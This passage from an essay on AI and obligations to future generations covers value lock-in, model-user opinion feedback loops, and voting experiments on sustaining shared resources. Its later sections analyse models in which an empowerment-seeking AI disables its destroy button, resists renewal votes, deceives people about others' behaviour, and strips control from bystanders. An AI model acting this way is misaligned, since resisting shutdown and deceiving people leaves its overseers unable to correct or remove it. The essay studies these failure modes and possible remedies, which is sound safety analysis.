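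Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, so the dispute is about how much resistance could achieve. They point out that even brutal regimes of the past depended on human workers and soldiers, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. The history that supports Jedlička's view comes from societies that depended on people in this way. It is good evidence against a smooth decline over the next few decades, when AI will still need people in many roles, but weaker evidence about a society that no longer needs them.

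### What researchers have measured

No experiment can follow an institution for centuries, but researchers have looked for early signs of lock-in among people's beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) warns of a loop in which language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to people and then learn from the people they have influenced.

Their mathematical model contains one AI and $N-1$ users who try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user makes a noisy measurement at every step, tells the AI their current estimate and hears the AI's summary of everybody's. Users treat the summary as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions. If the AI gives each user's stated confidence a weight of $\lambda_1$ and users give the AI's a weight of $\lambda_2$, the group settles on a false value whenever

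$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

Above this threshold, repetition multiplies the group's confidence at every step while fresh measurements add only a fixed amount, so the earliest errors never lose their influence. With 100 users and a weight of 0.11 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21, and the group settles on a false value. If the users halve their trust in the AI, the product falls to about 0.6 and they reach the true value. In simulations with the product at 1.1, all 15 runs ended at a false value.

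Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people and an authority. They took opinions from an internet debating forum on four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The authority summarized everybody's views, and the simulated people then revised theirs. On all four subjects, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This result is less surprising because the instructions specified how far the simulated people should trust the authority.

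For evidence about real people, they analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, especially about morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. Variety turned downward after each of the three switches to a newer model version that they could test. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

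Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and don't know what caused the drops. It covers a year, and less varied messages to a chatbot don't show that anyone has lost the ability to change their mind. The permanent error appears only in the model, which leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

Their loop could still affect an empowerment objective if language models supplied its list of possible goals, because the list would narrow as people's ideas narrowed.

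A study of real assistant use shows even less about lasting effects. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. Because they saw only single conversations, they couldn't tell how long a distorted belief lasted. Some users later regretted messages that the AI had written for them, so at least those users had recovered their own judgment. The researchers describe the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear as a more permanent form of disempowerment.

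### Why past attempts at permanence failed

The strongest doubt about lasting lock-in is historical. Rulers have often wanted their order to last for ever, and nearly all have failed. Finnveden and colleagues accept this and ask what brought regimes down, and whether advanced AI would remove those causes:

| Source of change | Past example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A single dominant power |
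| Death of leaders | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AI systems that don't age |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | An unbeatable lead, or nothing left to invent |
| Rebellion | Soldiers carry out coups or let them happen | Loyal AI soldiers and police |

A regime has to close all four routes and keep them closed. If it had an 80% chance of closing each one and the chances were independent, it would have only a 41% chance of closing all four. But success with one probably helps with the others, since a regime with loyal AI soldiers can fight both rebels and foreign armies. The routes may also differ greatly in importance. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg estimating that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer if people didn't age.

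History is less reassuring about permanent destruction. MacAskill gives the example of the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. The papacy has changed greatly since then, but nobody has brought back the Cathars' communities. A regime that falls after 12 years can still close off options for everyone who comes later, so an AI that disregards future people can do permanent harm even if no institution lasts.

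Lock-in will also happen eventually if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state that it cannot leave. Finnveden and colleagues consider this a solid reason to expect some features of society to stabilize. But the argument assumes that the yearly chance stays above some minimum, and people who learned to recognize such states could keep lowering it.

### Fixed rules that leave people freer

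Some permanent rules give later people more choices. A ban on selling oneself into slavery, for example, removes one option but protects many others. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to make some basic human rights permanent, and that some stability may be needed to keep worse values from becoming permanent.

Suppose that each generation can reach eight goals, or seven under a rule against abolishing elections. Without the rule, there is a 5% chance at each handover that somebody abolishes elections for good, which leaves everybody from then on with four goals. With $\xi=\eta=1$ and no discount, the AI prefers the rule if it counts at least eight generations, including the living one. With an endless line of generations, it prefers the rule if the yearly discount factor is at least about 0.99. An AI that counts only the living generation never adopts the rule, because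 the rule reduces the number of goals the living can reach. Such an AI would therefore lock in institutions that restrict later people but not those that protect them.

The case for the rule depends on the forecast chance that elections end at each handover. If that chance is 1% instead of 5%, the AI has to count 33 generations before the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. People who want to entrench their own values have reason to exaggerate the danger and can describe a lock as protection. MacAskill notes that a liberal may think it reckless to leave open the chance of a fascist takeover, and a fascist may think the same about liberal democracy.

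A rule that fixes how people make changes, but not which changes they make, is a better candidate for permanence. Finnveden and colleagues find it plausible that an institution should be stable against everything except approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A free press and fair elections would qualify more easily than a tax rate or an official religion.

### Whether a duty to preserve options is itself a lock-in

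A permanent duty to preserve options fits the definition of lock-in, since it takes away later people's option to abandon the duty. If later generations can repeal it, any one of them can do so and then close off whatever options it likes. If they can't, people alive now have imposed their own view of what matters on everyone after them.

One reply is that this lock-in is the least objectionable one available. Under the measure, losing the option to abolish the duty may put one goal out of reach but protect many others, as the rule about elections does. This reply works best for a short and general duty. A duty that an AI enforces through a formula is neither short nor general, because the formula fixes which goals count, how much inequality to tolerate and how much weight to give to people in 2300. Thoughtful people disagree about all of these.

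Another reply is to make the duty hard, but not impossible, to repeal. Suppose that each generation has a 5% chance of wanting to end it, independently of the others. If one generation can repeal it alone, the duty lasts 20 generations on average. If two generations in a row have to agree, it lasts 420 generations on average, or about 10,500 years. This would prevent a single reckless generation from ending the duty while still letting later people do so. However, a generation with a good reason to repeal it would also have to wait for the next one to agree. Expiry dates, which MacAskill proposes for new laws and institutions, would instead put the burden on those who want to keep the duty.

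Neither arrangement works if the AI enforcing it resists being replaced. Heitzig and Potham analyse a simple case with one person, a button that pauses the AI and a button that destroys it. For most settings, the AI leaves the pause button working but disables the other, because being destroyed would permanently end its help to the person. A law can lapse when people stop caring about it, but an AI that prevents its own destruction could go on enforcing a duty that everybody had come to regret. Its designer would have to keep the power to replace it outside its control, even when the AI calculates that replacement would reduce people's options.

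## Who may restrict the living for the sake of the unborn

Only living people can hold the power to replace an AI. Someone born in 2200 can't instruct the AI that acts for her today, correct its mistakes or dismiss it, although its decisions may shape her whole life. If the AI answers to the living, they can tell it to ignore her. If it answers to nobody, it can restrict the living for the sake of the unborn without the consent of either group.

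### Whether the living rule their successors

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living. Usufruct is the legal right to use something without damaging it. He concluded that one generation's debts don't bind the next. The letter gives nobody authority to command the living for the sake of later generations, but it doesn't entitle the living to ruin what they use either. Madison replied that the dead also leave improvements, and that people who benefit from them take on an obligation.

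The living have power over later generations, who have no such power over them. Schmidt and Barrett explain that, in republican theories of freedom, one person dominates another by having uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even without using it. Some republicans conclude that each generation dominates those that follow.

Beckman (2016), in *Power and future people's freedom*, accepts this only in part. He argues that greenhouse gas emissions don't dominate future people, because suffering from climate change is different from being subject to an earlier generation's power to interfere. A constitution, however, can dominate them under certain conditions. He concludes that constitutional provisions meant to protect future people from climate change are more likely to add to their domination than to reduce it. An AI that protected people in 2200 from floods through rules they couldn't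 change would be open to the same objection. The objection is serious, but it does little to justify allowing the floods, since people who lose their town to the sea also lose choices.

Schmidt and Barrett report Beckman's related argument that present governments can't rule future people at all, because future people can repeal or change the laws. Tyler John disagrees, because he thinks that whatever makes rulers answerable to the people they rule, such as coercion or domination, also holds between generations. In *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, Beckman (2025) answers a similar claim by Gosseries by arguing that imposing a burden on people isn't enough to govern them. Governing requires de facto authority, which earlier generations are unlikely ever to have over later ones.

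It is plausible that a majority of the living may decide on laws that affect the unborn, but not that it may install an AI that prevents its own destruction. In *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, Beckman (2023) distinguishes taking part in decisions about policy and law from determining the rules of the political framework. If a majority votes today to fell a forest, its successors will have fewer trees but can still choose their own institutions. Installing an AI that nobody can remove makes part of that choice for them.

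The living also have a claim against the AI. Most theories of legitimacy say that the right to rule depends on the people ruled. Either they consent, or they take part in a fair democratic procedure, or the rulers can justify the laws to every reasonable person. An AI that stopped Ines from felling her wood, or imposed the 97.5% saving rate that Dasgupta calculated, would meet none of these conditions unless the people it restricted had set it up to do so.

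Schmidt and Barrett cite John Halstead's argument that nearly all major theories of democracy allow an exception to democratic procedure, for the sake of better outcomes, when the moral stakes are very high. For an AI that gives every generation equal weight, this exception would cover almost everything it did, because so many people may live later that the stakes are nearly always very high. Schmidt and Barrett warn that a government in a permanent state of emergency should worry anyone who cares about the far future, since it could lock in bad values or slide into lasting tyranny.

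### Whether people protect their successors unaided

If the living already looked after their successors, an AI would have a weaker case for overruling them. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) uses a game to test whether people do this. Each group of five players stands for a generation. The first group receives a pool of 100 units, and each player can take up to 20. If the group takes 50 or fewer, the pool refills for the next group. If it takes more, every later group gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance of another, so a game lasts five generations on average.

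When players decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but in most groups a minority of players emptied the pool. Of the 18 pools that passed to a second generation, only four were still intact, and none was available to the fourth generation.

Hauser and colleagues then let each group vote. Every player proposed an amount, and everyone received the middle amount. All 20 pools survived in every generation, even though a selfish voter would have proposed 20 units.

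We can estimate how much of this the voting rule can explain by supposing that cooperators take 10 units and everyone else takes 20. Without a vote, all five players have to cooperate to save the pool, so if each has a 68% chance of cooperating, about 15% of groups will succeed. With a vote, three cooperators are enough, and 81% of groups will have at least three. The vote also changed how people behaved, since 88% of voters proposed 10 units or less. At that rate, 99% of groups would have a majority for restraint. Hauser and colleagues think voting reassures people who are willing to hold back but fear that others won't.

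The vote has to bind everybody. In another version of the game, three players were bound by a vote among themselves, while the other two chose freely how much to take. If those two take 20 units each, the three voters can save the pool only by taking three each. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound all five players, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three.

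Restraint also became less common as it required larger sacrifices. Each ten-unit cut in the amount a group could safely take lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points. Hauser and colleagues tested no limit below 30 units, at which each player had to give up 70% of the maximum. The sums were small, though; in a later version of the game, a player could earn at most \$1 in bonuses.

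*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) tested a more realistic version with 415 participants. Some knew that the pool would fail if they took more than 40 units, while others knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50. Voting consistently sustained the pools in both cases, though at least one pool collapsed in its tenth generation. Without voting, people often exhausted the pool, whether or not they knew the exact limit. Hauser worked on both studies, so the second isn't an independent replication.

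Future people might also gain from having somebody speak for them. In a 2017 experiment, Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues had some players negotiate on behalf of an imaginary future generation. With these negotiators, 60% of participants chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% without them. The negotiators were ordinary participants whom their successors had neither chosen nor instructed. This fits Beckman's view that a representative can sometimes be legitimate without authorization.

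But representatives don't always help. Balmford and colleagues cite an experiment by Manfred Milinski and others in which players elected representatives to decide for them, and cooperation fell. A representative who has to please the living may serve them at the expense of future generations. An AI that its users can replace at will might do the same.

The evidence from AI assistants is less encouraging than the voting results. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to empower one user, and these assistants often took control away from a bystander, though nothing in their objective told them to. Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which this must happen. An assistant may choose more actions that help the user at the bystander's expense than an assistant acting at random would. If the number of extra actions, multiplied by the smallest loss from any such action, exceeds the bystander's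 total gains elsewhere, the bystander ends up with less control. For example, if there are twenty extra actions and each takes at least 0.1 bits of control from the bystander, the bystander loses control overall when the gains elsewhere are below 2 bits.

People can also lose control without losing access to anything. Yang and colleagues point out that a person may be able to reach every state only because someone else provides access, while their own actions make little difference. A guardian could leave people in 2200 rich and safe without giving them any influence over what happened to them.

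### An AI trustee that nobody can dismiss

An AI would protect the unborn most fully if it had its own authority, such as the power to hold back part of a resource or veto a project. Human trustees can act for unborn beneficiaries, but courts can remove trustees who abuse their position. An AI trustee would need to be removable in a similar way, and an empowerment objective can give it a reason to resist removal.

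The example of the AI with a pause button and a destroy button shows how strong that reason can be. In Heitzig and Potham's model, one person has $x$ bits of control without the AI's help and more with it. Each working button adds a bit, because the person can choose whether to press it. At every step, the AI expects the person to want it paused with probability $p$ and to destroy it with probability $q$. The AI weighs the extra bit from the destroy button against the chance that the person will press it and end the AI's help for good.

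Their proof contains a slip that changes the numbers. It enters $y$ bits of power as $y^{-\xi\eta}$, but their definition of long-term power requires $2^{-\xi\eta y}$. If we use the definition, with $\xi=\eta=\rho=1$ and one bit of benefit from the AI, the AI leaves the destroy button enabled only if

$$q<\frac{1-\gamma_r}{\gamma_r}\cdot\frac{m}{2(1-m)},\qquad m=\frac{1+\gamma_r\,p}{4}$$

Here $m$ is the average term that each step adds to the sum when only the pause button works, as a fraction of the term without any AI. With a 5% chance of a pause, the second fraction is about 0.18. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the AI disables the destroy button unless the chance that people use it is below about 0.18% per step. At 0.999, the chance must be below about 0.018%. If a step is a year, the AI would leave the button working only if it expected people to use it less than once in about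 560 years at a discount factor of 0.99, or once in about 5,600 years at 0.999.

The more weight this AI gives the future, the less willing it is to let people shut it down. If it is destroyed, the person loses its help at every later step, and a higher discount factor $\gamma_r$ makes those steps count for more. The calculation is the same if a new person replaces the old one at each step, so $\gamma_r$ also sets how much later people count. As $\gamma_r$ approaches 1, the value at which every generation counts equally, the chance of being destroyed that the AI will tolerate falls to zero.

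Whether the AI leaves its pause button working depends mainly on how useful it is. If the AI adds $d$ bits of benefit, it leaves the button working only if the chance of a pause is below roughly $1/(2^d-1)$. With one bit, it always does. The limit is about 14% for three bits, 3% for five and 0.1% for ten. Heitzig and Potham's simulation, which uses the form in their proof, puts the limit for ten bits at about 9%. By their own definition, the AI would leave the button working in far fewer cases than their paper suggests. It would be least likely to do so where people had relied on it for generations and forgotten how to manage without it.

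### Giving the AI reasons to accept dismissal

The AI in this example doesn't account for the possibility that it is wrong. In its model, its help always has a small positive value, so pressing the destroy button is always a mistake. But people would want the button most if the AI were wrong, for example because its list of goals left out something that mattered to them.

Heitzig and Potham assume that the AI may break down or become corrupted, which is meant to limit people's dependence on it. These assumptions would also affect the destroy button. The table shows the highest chance of use per step at which the AI would leave the button enabled, with one bit of benefit and a 5% chance of a pause as before. In the third column, the AI expects a 2% chance per step of breaking down for good. In the last, it expects a 0.1% chance per step of a permanent fault that makes it ignore the pause button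 and leaves people one bit worse off than with no AI. It also expects people to destroy it as soon as this fault occurs, if they can. These chances are invented, but the results follow from the published definition.

| Discount factor per step | AI sure of itself | AI that may break down | AI that may turn harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.18% | 0.55% | 0.40% |
| 0.999 | 0.018% | 0.38% | Any chance |

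An AI that expects to break down anyway loses less if somebody destroys it. With a 2% chance of breakdown, the limit never falls below 0.36%, however much weight the AI gives later people. Assuming a breakdown shortens the period over which the AI counts its own help, while people's control at every later date keeps its full weight. The drawback is that the AI would neglect long projects it could have finished.

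In the last row, the possibility of a harmful fault reverses the effect of patience. Over thousands of steps such a fault is very likely, and an AI that nobody could stop would be worse than having no AI. Giving later people more weight therefore makes an AI less willing to accept dismissal if it trusts itself completely, but can make it more willing if it allows for its own errors.

The remedy relies on the designer's estimate of how often the AI will go wrong, and it assumes that a fault will leave the button working. A corrupted AI might disable the button before anyone presses it. So these assumptions can reduce the AI's reason to resist, but they don't remove the need for a button it can't disable.

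A renewal rule like the one MacAskill proposes for new laws would raise the same difficulty. Suppose an AI's authority lapses every 20 years unless people renew it, and the AI expects a 10% chance of refusal at each vote. That is about 0.5% a year, nearly three times the chance that the AI that is sure of itself would accept at 0.99. The AI would have a reason to prevent the vote or influence the result. People would have to control the expiry date themselves, perhaps by making the AI's access to money and machinery end automatically.

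### An AI that advises

The living could instead keep every decision and use the AI as an adviser. It could tell a parliament how many goals people in 2150 are likely to be able to reach with and without a dam. This avoids the objection from consent, and nobody has to obey the AI after its makers have died. Schmidt and Barrett cite a survey by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter in which most laypeople and legal professionals thought that the law should protect future people much more than it does, so people might be willing to listen to such an adviser.

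The AI's influence would depend on people believing it, and an empowerment objective can reward deception. Heitzig and Potham warn that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour where true beliefs would lead to worse results. The extraction game is such a case. Many players hold back only if they expect others to do the same, so an adviser could save the pool by telling each player that the other four had already agreed. Later generations would benefit from the lie, so the AI would have more reason to tell it the more weight it gave them. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the AI for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the AI predicts. The penalty covers only those beliefs, so an adviser could still exaggerate the damage that a dam would do in 2150, which nobody alive could check.

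Advice also does little if the people whose choices matter most ignore it. Voting saved the pools because it overruled the minority who would have emptied them, which an adviser can't do.

### Limits that the living set

A legislature could instead ban AIs from doing a few things, such as making a river permanently undrinkable, or helping anyone else do them. The AI would then be enforcing a decision of living people, who could consent to it in the ordinary way. Constitutions already contain such promises. Gallarati, in *The Future Rights of Present Generations*, counts more than 80 that mention future generations' rights or interests, or the need to preserve natural resources for them.

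Beckman's objection to constitutional protection also applies here, because a limit that later people can't repeal is a way of ruling them. As with a permanent duty to preserve options, the objection is weaker if the limit is narrow and later people can repeal it.

Nate Soares argues for a similar restraint in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He expects that a small group of AI developers may have to act alone to prevent a catastrophe. He thinks they should stop the immediate danger, then leave decisions about what the future should look like to a process that allows for moral growth, without building in anyone's present values. One commenter called planning for unilateral action risky and argued that governments can reach agreements faster than people assume. For example, Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, and countries signed one in 1972.

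The dispute matters because a limit that binds only some AI systems may achieve little. If one country forbids its AI systems to help drain a shared aquifer and its neighbour doesn't, the first is like the three voters and the neighbour is like the two players who took what they liked. A game with five players and small stakes is weak evidence about how states behave, but in both cases some can take what others leave in the shared stock.

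Refusing to help takes less authority than preventing people from acting. An AI that won't fell Ines's wood leaves her free to fell it herself, whereas one that guards the wood needs a right to command her. But this difference shrinks as people hand more work to AI. If AI systems drive every timber lorry and run every sawmill, their refusal has the same effect as a ban, and the people it affects should be able to vote on it.
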